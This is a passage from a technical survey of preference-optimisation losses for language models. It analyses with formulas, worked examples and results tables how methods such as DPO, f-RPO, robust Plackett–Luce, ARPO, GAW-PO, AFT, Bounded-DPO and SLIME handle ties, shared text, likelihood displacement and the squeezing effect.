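If A and B are equally good and the dataset records A as the winner, another annotator might have reversed the label. A hinge loss with a target margin of 2 still pushes at full strength until A leads by 2. With $\beta=0.05$, the difference between the two log-probabilities has then changed by 40, which multiplies the odds of A against B by about $2\times10^{17}$.

For a hinge loss, it is enough to set the margin to zero for ties, because the gradient is then zero whenever A's score is at least equal to B's. A logistic loss has to count both orders equally, as if each answer had won half the time. Its gradient is then zero when the scores are equal and otherwise pulls them together. Soft targets have the same effect on two answers with equal ratings. UNM-DPO estimates one uncertainty scale for the whole prompt, so it can't treat a tied pair differently from the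 other pairs in a list.

All of this relies on accurate ratings. If the judge gives the same rating to an answer that says 5 milligrams and one that says 50, counting both orders equally pulls their scores back together whenever the model begins to score them differently. This is worse than filtering, which only loses the example.

### Pushes that depend on rank

f-RPO, the method that Haldar and colleagues propose, treats a ranking as a source of good and bad examples instead of comparing scores directly. We can think of drawing a rank $i$ with probability proportional to the number of answers below it, and then a lower rank $j$ with probability proportional to the distance $j-i$. The answer at rank $i$ serves as the good example and the one at rank $j$ as the bad one. The probabilities that the answer at any given rank $i$ is drawn as the good or the bad example are $w^+_i$ and $w^-_i$,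 respectively.

Training then makes the scores distinguish the good examples from the bad ones as well as possible. Each measure of the difference between two distributions, called a divergence, gives a different loss. The two that worked best are total variation and reverse KL:

$$L_{\text{TV}}=\tfrac12\sum_i(w^-_i-w^+_i)\,\sigma(s_i),\qquad \text{push on } i=\tfrac12(w^+_i-w^-_i)\,\sigma(s_i)\,\sigma(-s_i)$$

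$$L_{\text{RKL}}=\sum_i\big(w^+_i e^{-s_i}+w^-_i s_i\big),\qquad \text{push on } i=w^+_i e^{-s_i}-w^-_i$$

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight as a good example | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Weight as a bad example | 0 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Push, total variation | +0.049 | +0.025 | −0.014 | −0.048 |
| Push, reverse KL | +0.184 | +0.039 | −0.141 | −0.639 |

Both versions raise B. If the annotator had put B first by mistake, A and B would swap pushes, and neither would fall. In a list of five, the first three answers rise at the start of training. The pushes don't sum to zero, because each answer's push depends on its own score, so the loss rewards a higher score for A as well as a larger lead over the other answers.

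The drawback is that f-RPO raises the second answer whatever is wrong with it. If the copy with the wrong dose comes second, f-RPO with total variation raises it half as strongly as the correct answer. The ratings don't affect this because the weights depend only on rank.

Haldar and colleagues trained base models, which had not learned to follow instructions, on 1,675 of the filtered lists. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before training. The table shows the win rates alongside those for Mallows-RCPO, another recent ranking loss.

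| Loss | Qwen 1.5B (%) | Llama 3B (%) | Gemma 2B (%) | Llama 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Plackett–Luce | 56.5 | 68.9 | 51.3 | 48.6 |
| Mallows-RCPO | 58.8 | 83.2 | 61.7 | 50.8 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1 | 88.3 | 69.1 | 51.2 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2 | 94.8 | 65.8 | 55.3 |

These large differences don't show how the losses handle near-ties, which the filter had removed. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, the untrained 1.5B model replied with an unrelated question, and the model trained with Plackett–Luce repeated the prompt and then a stray token. A loss that directly raises the probability of good answers teaches such a model to answer at all, much as supervised fine-tuning would, and this may be a simpler explanation for the differences.

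f-RPO also improved the order in which the models ranked the test answers. With Qwen 7B, the rank correlation with the reward model's order was 0.439 before training, 0.453 after Plackett–Luce and 0.486 after f-RPO with total variation. However, the f-RPO model gave the best answer the highest score in only 28.4 per cent of the test lists, compared with 29.3 per cent before training and 30.5 after Plackett–Luce. One would expect this from a loss that lifts the second answer along with the first, but the difference from Plackett–Luce is only about eight of the 369 test lists, and with the 1.5B model f-RPO was ahead on this measure too.

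### Training against the worst ranking

Wu and colleagues keep the Plackett–Luce loss and allow for errors in the label. Their loss gives the recorded ranking $r$ a weight of $1-\rho$ and the remaining $\rho$ to whichever ranking makes the loss largest:

$$L_{\text{rob}}=(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{PL}}(r)+\rho\,\max_{r'}L_{\text{PL}}(r')$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking always sorts the answers by their current scores, lowest first, so there is no need to try all 40,320 possible rankings of eight answers.

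For a single pair, the effect is easy to work out. If the model already scores the preferred answer higher, the worst ranking is the reverse of the recorded one, and the push on the preferred answer becomes

$$(1-\rho)\,\sigma(-g)-\rho\,\sigma(g)=\sigma(-g)-\rho$$

This is DPO's push minus $\rho$. It reaches zero at a gap of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is 2.94 for $\rho=0.05$. If the gap is negative, the recorded order is the worst one, and the push is the same as DPO's. As soon as A scores slightly higher than an equally good B, the push is therefore 0.45 instead of 0.50, and the loss keeps separating the two beyond the hinge's target of 2.

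In the four-answer example, $\rho=0.05$ changes the Plackett–Luce pushes from +0.605, −0.048, −0.316 and −0.240 to +0.535, −0.086, −0.269 and −0.180. B gets a stronger downward push because the worst ranking puts the two highest-scoring answers last. The likely mistake in this list is a swap of A and B, but the loss guards against a complete reversal. In practice, the loss mostly stops all the gaps from growing too wide.

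The experiments support this reading. Wu and colleagues trained on four-answer lists from UltraFeedback after damaging some of the rankings, either by swapping the two neighbouring answers with the closest ratings or by moving a lower-ranked answer to the top. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B then ordered answers in undamaged test lists, measured by Kendall's rank correlation (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order).

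| Training rankings | Plackett–Luce | Robust, $\rho=0.05$ | Robust, $\rho=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest pair swapped in 40% of lists | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Closest pair swapped in every list | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Lower answer moved to the top in 40% of lists | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Lower answer moved to the top in every list | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

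Swapping the closest pair in every list did surprisingly little harm. The model trained with plain Plackett–Luce still ordered 66 per cent of pairs correctly, down from 68. The robust loss gained 0.005 to 0.008 with these swaps but lost 0.015 on undamaged rankings, and with $\rho=0.10$ it did worse than the plain loss throughout. With the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it gained 0.018 when every closest pair was swapped, but ordinary DPO did equally well. The robust loss helped most clearly when every list had a wrong answer at the top, which is a different problem from a near-tie.

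The correction helped more when the model generated its own lists during training and a reward model ranked them. Without it, increasing the list from two answers to four lowered Qwen3-8B's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers from 25.0 to 23.8 per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge. With $\rho=0.05$, the same change raised the win rate from 27.7 to 28.9 per cent. The best value of $\rho$ differed for the smaller model, so a trainer has to search for it.

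This is the least harmful remedy for an uncertain order when B contains the wrong dose. The loss still pushes the two answers apart with a force of 0.45 at the start, and its only drawback is that it limits how far apart they can get, even when the annotator was certain.

### How lowering one answer lowers another

Even a correct label can lead to trouble when the answers share text, because the optimiser changes parameters and not scores. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling gradient entanglement. Write $a$ for the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability with respect to the parameters and $b$ for the gradient of the rejected answer's. With a learning rate $\eta$, a DPO step changes the parameters by

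$$\Delta\theta=C\,(a-b),\qquad C=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-g)$$

For a small step, the change in a log-probability is the inner product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$, so

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\|a\|^2-\langle a,b\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle a,b\rangle-\|b\|^2\big)$$

The difference between the two changes is $C\|a-b\|^2$, which is never negative, so the gap grows as intended. But the preferred answer's own probability falls whenever

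$$\langle a,b\rangle>\|a\|^2$$

This is a case of likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer's probability falls while its lead over the rejected answer grows. Dividing both sides by $\|a\|\|b\|$ gives an equivalent condition, that the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds $\|a\|/\|b\|$. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the preferred answer's probability can fall only if the rejected answer has the longer gradient. Yuan and colleagues found that it often does.

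If $\|a\|=1$, $\|b\|=1.5$ and the cosine is 0.8, the inner product is 1.2, so the preferred answer's log-probability changes by $-0.2C$ and the rejected answer's by $-1.05C$. If the lengths were swapped, both would rise, the preferred answer's by $1.05C$ and the rejected answer's by $0.2C$. This second outcome may be more worrying for a safety dataset, because the harmful answer becomes more likely while the loss falls.

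The calculation extends to lists. If A is the only answer with an upward push and the pushes sum to zero, A falls when

$$\sum_{j\ne A}v_j\,\langle a_A,a_j\rangle>\|a_A\|^2$$

where $a_j$ is the gradient of answer $j$'s log-probability and $v_j$ is its share of the downward push. Suppose $\|a_A\|^2=1$ and the inner products of A's gradient with those of B, C and D are 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1, because B shares the most text with A. The outcome then depends on how much of the push falls on B.

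| Loss | B's share of the push | Weighted inner product | A's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on A and B only | 100% | 1.20 | falls |
| Hard Preference Sampling, $\gamma=1$ | 91% | 1.13 | falls |
| Top-one | 65% | 0.94 | rises slightly |
| Full Plackett–Luce | 8% | 0.40 | rises |

If the best rejected answer is worded similarly to the preferred answer, losses that concentrate on that rejected answer are the most likely to lower the preferred answer's probability.

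### Why shared words cause the overlap

Yuan and colleagues trace the overlap to individual tokens. If each answer is a single token, both probabilities come from the same softmax, so raising one lowers the other. Their gradients then have a negative inner product, and DPO works as intended. In longer answers, the gradients behave this way for the words that differ but not for the words both answers share.

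When a preferred and a rejected answer differ by only one word in the middle, the words before it have the same context in both answers, so the loss's upward and downward pushes on their probabilities cancel exactly. At the differing word, the probability of the preferred choice rises. The words after it are the same in both answers but have different contexts, and the model usually gives them higher probability after the right word than after the wrong one.

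The preferred answer can become less likely if the model is more certain of the shared tokens in it than in the rejected answer. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the model gives the shared next token a probability of 0.9 in the preferred answer and 0.7 in the rejected one. In a simplified model whose only parameters are the token scores, common to both contexts, the gradients of the shared token's log-probability are $a = (0.1,-0.1)$ and $b = (0.3,-0.3)$. A training step then changes its log-probability in the preferred answer by $\|a\|^2 - a \cdot b = 0.02 - 0.06 = -0.04$, in units of the step size. If the two options at the differing token are equally likely, the preferred option's log-probability rises by 1.0. Twenty-five shared tokens after the difference cancel that gain, and more than 25 make the whole answer less likely.

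Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", DPO raised the probability of the preferred answer. That probability fell when both answers continued with the word "sentiment", and it fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

In the two cases with shared endings, the preferred answer's probability fell even though the measured gradients didn't meet the condition for a fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation for small steps is too loose. The condition explains the direction of the effect, but it isn't a reliable test for a particular pair. Other mechanisms can also lower the preferred answer's probability, such as the squeezing effect, which doesn't require shared text.

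They also outline a remedy, which is to divide each gradient by its length before subtracting. The two log-probabilities then change by

$$+C\,\|a\|\,(1-\cos\varphi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad -C\,\|b\|\,(1-\cos\varphi)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. For small steps, the preferred answer never falls and the rejected one never rises. With the lengths and cosine used above, the changes are $+0.2C$ and $-0.3C$. But if B copies A except for the dose, the cosine might be 0.98, and the changes shrink to $+0.02C$ and $-0.03C$. The pair that differs only in its decisive word is the one the model learns from most slowly. The method also needs a separate gradient for each answer, which takes extra memory.

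### Rejecting similar translations less

Translation is an extreme case of shared text because two good translations of a sentence often differ by only a few words. In *X-ALMA*, Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024) trained a translation model for 50 languages. They ranked a reference translation above the model's own and, for widely used languages, also ranked GPT-4o's correction of the model's translation above the uncorrected version.

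Existing preference losses made the model avoid the style of the preferred translations as well as the errors in the rejected ones. Xu and colleagues named this over-rejection. Their method, ARPO, multiplies the rejected answer's log-probability by a factor $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$L_{\text{ARPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\tau\,\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

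$$\tau=\min\big(e^{1.5\,z}-1,\;1\big)$$

Here $z$ is the absolute difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. The last term is the ordinary supervised training loss on the preferred translation. Setting $\tau=1$ gives the loss of an earlier method, CPO, so the two methods differ only in the factor $\tau$.

The rejected answer counts in full only when $z$ reaches 0.46. Suppose both translations have 30 tokens, with average log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.1. Then $\tau$ is 0.16. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\tau$ held constant, ARPO reduces the downward push on the rejected translation from 0.43 under CPO to 0.15, and raises the upward push on the preferred one from 0.43 to 0.92. Training on similar pairs with ARPO is therefore close to supervised learning.

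Xu and colleagues compared the losses on a group of six languages, including Finnish, Georgian and Korean. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference translation, while COMET-22 and XCOMET-XL are trained models that estimate translation quality. The table also includes KTO, which scores preferred and rejected answers separately. "Supervised term" means the last term of the ARPO loss.

| Training | BLEU, from English | COMET-22, from English | BLEU, into English | XCOMET-XL, into English |
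|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.5 | 90.1 | 32.1 | 77.4 |
| DPO with supervised term | 23.5 | 90.2 | 27.8 | 77.4 |
| KTO with supervised term | 26.4 | 90.3 | 29.2 | 77.1 |
| CPO | 22.2 | 90.2 | 26.5 | 77.0 |
| ARPO | 27.8 | 90.6 | 32.2 | 78.4 |

CPO lowered BLEU by 4.3 points when translating from English and by 5.6 when translating into English, while the quality estimates hardly changed. Most of its translations were therefore still accurate but worded differently, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. ARPO restored BLEU and improved quality by smaller amounts. DPO and SimPO, without the supervised term, did far more damage. When translating from English, DPO's COMET-22 score fell to 53.6 and SimPO's to 16.7, too low for a usable translation.

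The comparison between CPO and ARPO isolates the effect of the factor $\tau$, but it doesn't show whether the rule that sets $\tau$ works better than a constant factor such as 0.2.

The rule has a serious weakness when one word is decisive. Because $z$ is an average over the whole answer, a single wrong word affects it less in a longer answer. If the wrong dose lowers the rejected answer's log-probability by 3 and everything else is equal, $\tau$ is 0.16 for an answer of 30 tokens but only 0.05 for one of 100. If the model gives 50 milligrams the same probability as 5, $\tau$ is zero and the loss doesn't penalise the error. The same happens with a completely different answer whose average log-probability matches, because $z$ measures likelihood, not similarity of text.

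### Penalising some words more than others

A more precise remedy is to reduce the penalty only on the words that don't deserve it. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, do this by giving every token of the rejected answer its own weight in the DPO loss. Before training, they compute the gradient of each rejected token's log-probability and take its inner product with two other gradients. One comes from the preferred answer to the same prompt, and the other is the average over all preferred answers in the dataset. The larger of the two products is the token's alignment $h_t$, and the weight is

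$$w_t=\sigma\left(-\frac{h_t}{\max_{t'}|h_{t'}|}\right)$$

When a token's alignment is high, lowering its probability would also make preferred answers less likely, so the token gets a low weight. The tokens of the preferred answer keep a weight of 1.

Using gradients lets the method take context into account. Dutulescu and colleagues contrast it with AAO, which reduces the penalty on any rejected token that closely matches one in the preferred answer. In their arithmetic example, the rejected solution wrongly uses the number 2, which the correct solution uses in a different place. AAO would treat the 2 as shared text and penalize the error less.

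Computing gradients for every token of a large model would take too much computation, so Dutulescu and colleagues computed them only for a small set of added parameters and stored just the inner products. They trained Olmo 3 7B on about 209,000 preference pairs. Averaged over 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, GAW-PO beat DPO by 0.97 points and the best competing method by 0.65. When they lowered $\beta$, DPO's results worsened sharply while GAW-PO's kept improving.

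Some of that stability may come from a smaller total penalty. The fraction inside the logistic function lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A token with no alignment keeps half of its penalty, and even the most harmful token in an answer loses at least a quarter.

The wrong dose, the one word that matters, therefore gets a weaker push than under DPO. The narrow range of weights also limits how well the method can single it out. If the dose in a 50-word rejected answer has a weight of 0.62 and the other 49 words, which are shared, have weights of about 0.29, the shared words still carry 96 per cent of the total weight, compared with 98 per cent under DPO.

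The unequal weights also let the model reduce the loss without learning which dose is right. In DPO, the words before the first difference between the two answers cancel out of the gap. In GAW-PO, those words have a weight of 1 in the preferred answer and 0.29 in the rejected one, so the model can widen the weighted gap by making the shared opening more likely. As that gap grows, the training signal for the dose weakens. ARPO has the same problem because its factor also breaks the cancellation.

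Step-DPO, a method for mathematical reasoning, avoids this side effect by contrasting a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same correct opening. The opening is treated as part of the prompt, so the loss excludes it. Preparing the data takes more work, because a person or a strong language model has to find the first wrong step in each rejected answer.

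## Rejected answers pushed down without limit

A preferred answer can also lose probability when it shares no text with the rejected ones, because a loss built on score differences can keep falling while every answer on the list becomes less likely. That probability then goes to outputs outside the list, which nobody has rated.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, with DPO on pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and measured this effect. The log-probability of the rejected answers fell by an average of 26.35 and that of the preferred answers by 11.90, so a typical preferred answer became about 150,000 times less likely. The gap between the two still grew by 14.45, which counts as success by DPO's measure. The log-probability of unrelated answers fell by 27.55, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85.

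### The squeezing effect

The reason why likely outputs gain lies in the softmax. Consider one choice among several outputs, where output $j$ has probability $p_j$ and the model computes these probabilities from raw scores $z_j$, called logits. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p_r$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_r=-\eta\,(1-p_r),\qquad \Delta z_j=+\eta\,p_j\quad(j\neq r)$$

All the other logits rise, each in proportion to the probability that its output already has. The most likely output gets the biggest increase, and because the probabilities must sum to one, it gains at the expense of the rest. For a small step,

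$$\Delta\log p_j\approx\eta\Big(p_j+p_r-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)\quad(j\neq r)$$

so an output gains only if its probability plus that of the rejected output exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities.

Suppose the most likely output has a probability of 0.70, the preferred one 0.15, another plausible one 0.12, and three rejected ones 0.01 each. The table shows the result of a step with $\eta=1$ that lowers either one rejected output or all three.

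| Output | Start | One lowered | Three lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.700 | 0.809 | 0.932 |
| Preferred | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.038 |
| Other plausible | 0.120 | 0.078 | 0.028 |
| Each lowered output | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Lowering one rejected output frees less than 0.01 of probability, but the preferred output loses a third of its probability. If the rejected output had been the one with probability 0.70, lowering it would have raised all the others, and the preferred output would have gone from 0.15 to 0.20. The harm comes from continuing to lower outputs that are already unlikely.

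Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Mouiche and Bahi reproduced it in logistic regression with 50 and with 1,000 classes, so it doesn't require a deep network.

The last column shows three full pushes, which a loss that sums over separate pairs can produce. The top-one loss divides a total push of at most 1 among the rejected answers. If each of the three outputs got a third of a push, the preferred output would fall to 0.100, the same as with one full push. At a given learning rate, a long list of rejected answers is therefore more dangerous with a loss that sums over pairs.

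The table leaves out the upward push on the preferred answer. In a single softmax, an equal upward push would cancel the increase in the other logits, and lowering one rejected output would leave the preferred output at 0.33. The increase also cancels for a list whenever the pushes sum to zero. Squeezing is therefore a problem mainly in answers of several tokens. After the first word that differs, the rejected answer's contexts no longer occur in the preferred answer, so only the downward push acts there. Each rejected answer on a list adds more of these contexts. Since all contexts share the model's parameters, the concentration of probability can spread from them to the preferred answer.

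Squeezing is thus one cause of what Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. Gradient entanglement between similar answers is another.

DPO's effect on the probability of preferred answers varies widely with the model and dataset. On the same dataset, Mouiche and Bahi found that DPO lowered the preferred answers' log-probability by 6.24 with Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's preferred answers became more likely.

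### Two studies of lists

The evidence from lists of answers comes from two studies that predate 2025 and used models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The later one, *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, May 2024), trained LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Its framework, AMP, gives each prompt up to five answers, usually a reference answer and others from LLaVA models of decreasing size, and applies the DPO loss to every pair. The loss fell normally, but the trained model sometimes repeated words or phrases. Zhang and colleagues attribute the repetition to the probabilities of the better and worse answers falling together.

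The earlier study, from September 2023, has more numbers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, introduced Alignment Fine-Tuning (AFT) for reasoning problems. For their ranking experiment, they took 1,000 training questions from GSM8K, sampled eight worked solutions to each, and had ChatGPT rate them. The basic loss puts all pairs inside one logarithm:

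$$L=\log\Big[1+\sum_{i<j}e^{\,s_j-s_i}\Big]$$

Here answer 1 is the best, and the score is the average log-probability per token, without a reference model. They compared this loss with PRO and with RRHF, which applies a hinge loss with a target margin of zero to all pairs. In every case, they also kept the ordinary supervised loss on the reference solution. The table shows results for LLaMA-7B. The middle column is the share of comparisons in which the model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to correct solutions, so lower is better.

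| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Correct scored higher (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 20.8 | 68.7 | 1.60 |
| With RRHF | 7.5 | 87.4 | 1.80 |
| With PRO | 18.7 | 86.6 | 2.34 |
| With the loss above | 7.0 | 88.9 | 7.81 |

All three losses made the model better at recognising correct solutions but worse at writing them. One model trained with AFT but without its protective constraint answered a word problem about crayons by repeating the same fractions over and over.

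Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to the downward pushes. They argue that the rejected solutions come from a capable model and contain much that is sound, so lowering their probability too far damages the model's ability to write at all. Their table only partly fits this account. With RRHF, correct solutions became only slightly less likely, but the model lost almost two thirds of its accuracy. With PRO, they became much less likely, but accuracy fell by only two points. The fall in the correct solutions' probability therefore predicts the damage poorly. Which outputs gain probability may matter more, but neither study measured this. Repetition would be consistent with squeezing, since the most likely next token takes an ever larger share of the probability, but the link remains an inference.

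Pushing rejected answers down less strongly helped but didn't solve the problem. With the weight of RRHF's loss reduced to a tenth, accuracy recovered to 18.8 per cent, still below that of supervised training alone. PRO's accuracy dropped from 18.7 to 7.2 per cent without its temperatures, which reduce the push on answers of nearly equal quality.

They make the same criticism of DPO based only on its gradient, since they didn't train a model with it. The tests therefore don't show whether DPO's reference model and small $\beta$ would have prevented a collapse on these lists.

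### Removing the downward push, or reversing it

One of AFT's two remedies, the detached constraint, treats the worse answer's score in each pair as a fixed number, so no gradient flows through it. The loss can then raise the better answer's score but can't lower the worse one's.

The boundary constraint allows some lowering, down to a chosen distance $d$ below the lowest-scoring better answer. Write $s^*_j$ for the lowest score among the answers that rank above answer $j$. The loss becomes

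$$L=\log\Big[1+\sum_{i<j}\big(e^{\,s_j-s_i}+e^{\,T_{ij}-s_j}\big)\Big],\qquad T_{ij}=2(s^*_j-d)-s_i$$

In each pair, the push on the worse answer is proportional to

$$e^{\,T_{ij}-s_j}-e^{\,s_j-s_i}$$

which is zero exactly at $s_j=s^*_j-d$. Above that boundary the answer is pushed down, and below it the push turns upward.

The table shows the pushes in the four-answer example, with $d=1$ for the boundary, and the GSM8K accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured for LLaMA-7B. They used $d=0.05$, which suits the smaller scale of per-token scores.

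| Version of the loss | A | B | C | D | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | +0.472 | −0.144 | −0.221 | −0.107 | 7.0 |
| Only the worst answers detached | +0.472 | −0.144 | −0.221 | 0 | 12.6 |
| All worse answers detached | +0.472 | +0.164 | +0.056 | 0 | 25.7 |
| Boundary | +0.284 | −0.062 | −0.021 | +0.197 | 26.1 |

They tried the second version in the hope that limiting how far the worst answers could fall would also protect the answers above them. It didn't, because the loss still pushes the middle answers down overall. Protecting all the worse answers raised accuracy well above the 20.8 per cent of supervised training. The detached constraint also fixed the other two losses, raising RRHF to 25.5 per cent and PRO to 25.8 per cent. With the downward pushes removed, the choice of ranking loss makes little difference to accuracy.

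With the detached constraint, the loss no longer pushes any answer down. It becomes supervised learning on the better answers, with weights that depend on the scores of the worse ones. A simpler baseline, which adds only the best sampled solutions to the supervised data, reached 25.1 per cent. Averaged over four models, this baseline scored 29.0 per cent and AFT with the boundary scored 29.9. Most of the gain over supervised training therefore came from having more good solutions to imitate, and the rejected solutions added about one point.

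D's column shows a drawback of the boundary. D's score of −1.5 is below its boundary of −0.8, so the loss raises the score of the worst answer on the list. The distance also needs tuning. Of the values tried on the ranking data, the best was 0.05 for one model and 0.15 for the other three. These distances allow the average token probability of a worse answer to drop about 5 or 14 per cent below that of the lowest-scoring better one. Accuracy was lower with distances that were too small or too large.

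The boundary also moves, falling if the better answers lose probability. Wang and colleagues treat $T_{ij}$ as a constant in their derivation, which gives the list a net upward push. If an implementation lets the gradient flow through $T_{ij}$, the loss again depends only on score differences, so the pushes sum to zero and nothing in the loss stops all the scores from falling together.

### Holding up the preferred answer

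AMP's remedy leaves the downward pushes alone and adds a reward for the probability of the best answer. Every pair that contains the best answer gets the extra term, so for $K$ answers the total loss is

$$L=-\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)-(K-1)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}$$

where $y_1$ is the best answer. (The printed formula for the total has an additional minus sign in front, which would reverse the training if someone copied it literally.) The reference model doesn't change, so the extra term has the same gradient as supervised learning on $y_1$. It is also very strong. With four answers and $\beta=0.1$, it pushes the log-probability of the best answer up with a force of 3, while the three comparisons at the start of training contribute 0.15.

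Zhang and colleagues apply the term only to the best answer, to avoid promoting answers of medium quality. They also acknowledge that the quality of the reference answers limits the trained model, because some come from language models and may contain errors that are hard to notice. Training the model strongly to imitate such answers makes this problem worse.

With the extra term, increasing the list from two answers to four reduced the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 47 to 35 per cent, and adding a fifth raised it to 41. But the paper doesn't test the same loss without the term, so the term's contribution is unknown. AFT's experiments also give reason to doubt that supporting one good answer is always enough, because the models that collapsed were trained with a supervised loss on the reference solution throughout.

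Bounded-DPO, from June 2025, instead limits how much the loss can gain from lowering a rejected answer. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, replace the rejected answer's probability in the DPO loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the trained and reference models. Write $\rho=\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$ for the fraction of its original probability that the rejected answer still has. The loss is then

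$$L_{\text{BDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(s(y_w)-\beta\log\big(\lambda\rho+1-\lambda\big)\Big)$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is DPO. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, even reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero adds only 0.069 to the gap, so any further increase has to come from the preferred answer.

The limit also gives the preferred answer a floor. At the start, the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, that expression can't become negative, which requires

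$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\;\ge\;\lambda\rho+1-\lambda\;\ge\;1-\lambda$$

So with $\lambda=0.5$ the preferred answer keeps at least half of its original probability. This isn't guaranteed for every answer in real training, which lowers the average loss over many prompts but can still raise the loss on an individual pair.

Cho and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradient grows without bound as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. This is true of the gradient with respect to the probability, but the gradient with respect to the log-probability never exceeds $\beta$. DPO's problem is that it keeps pushing the rejected answer's probability down.

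They trained Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 instructions. A program can check whether a model followed each one. For the GSM8K test, they trained the smaller model on a separate dataset of reasoning problems. DPO-Positive, an earlier method, adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
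|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO, $\lambda=0.5$ | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO beat the next best method by less than a point in each column, with one training run per setting. It beat DPO at every value of $\lambda$ tested, and 0.5 worked best.

The method almost stops pushing down long rejected answers very early in training. With $\lambda=0.5$, the downward push on the rejected answer's log-probability is $\rho/(1+\rho)$ times the upward push on the preferred one. This ratio starts at one half and drops to 9 per cent by the time the rejected answer has a tenth of its original probability. In an answer of 200 tokens, each token's probability has to fall by only about 1 per cent to reach that point. From then on, training is mostly supervised learning on the preferred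 answer.

Cho and colleagues tested the method only on single pairs and left prompts with several answers to future work. The two later methods, SLIME and Gradient-Gated DPO, were also developed and tested on pairs, so their behaviour on lists of answers is unknown.

### Floors under rejected tokens

*SLIME*, from February 2026, puts an absolute floor under the tokens of the rejected answer. Besides a supervised term on the preferred answer with a weight of 0.1, the loss contains this penalty, averaged over the rejected answer's tokens $t$:

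$$L_{\text{floor}}=0.1\;\text{softplus}\big(-\log\pi_\theta(t)-\delta\big)^{2.5},\qquad \text{softplus}(z)=\log(1+e^z)$$

With $\delta=1.25$, the penalty becomes noticeable when a token's probability drops below about 0.29. Before averaging, the upward push on the token's log-probability is 0.03 at a probability of 0.5, 0.29 at 0.1 and 1.5 at 0.01. Unlike AFT's boundary, this floor doesn't move when the preferred answer becomes less likely.

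The comparison between the answers uses two margins. If $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's, then

$$L_{\text{dist}}=\max(0,\,m_h-\Delta)\;\sigma\big(\kappa(m_s-\Delta)\big)$$

with a hard margin $m_h=1.5$, a soft margin $m_s=1$ and $\kappa=2.5$. The first factor is an ordinary hinge, so the loss is zero once the gap reaches 1.5. The second weakens the push as the gap approaches that point. The push is 1.19 at a gap of zero, 0.81 at a gap of 1 and 0.22 just before the hard margin, where a plain hinge would still push with a force of 1.

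According to the paper, SLIME beat DPO and SimPO on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of three to four billion parameters.

The floor has a serious drawback when a word is unlikely because it is wrong. Suppose the model gives the wrong dose of a medicine a probability of only 0.01. The floor term then pushes that word up harder than any more probable word in the answer, and once the gap exceeds 1.5, the comparison no longer pushes it down.

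Gradient-Gated DPO (Gate-DPO), from May 2026, weakens the downward push on unlikely answers without ever reversing it. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected answer's score by a gate between 0 and 1:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-G\,s(y_l)\big),\qquad G=\sigma\big(\alpha(u-\tau)\big)$$

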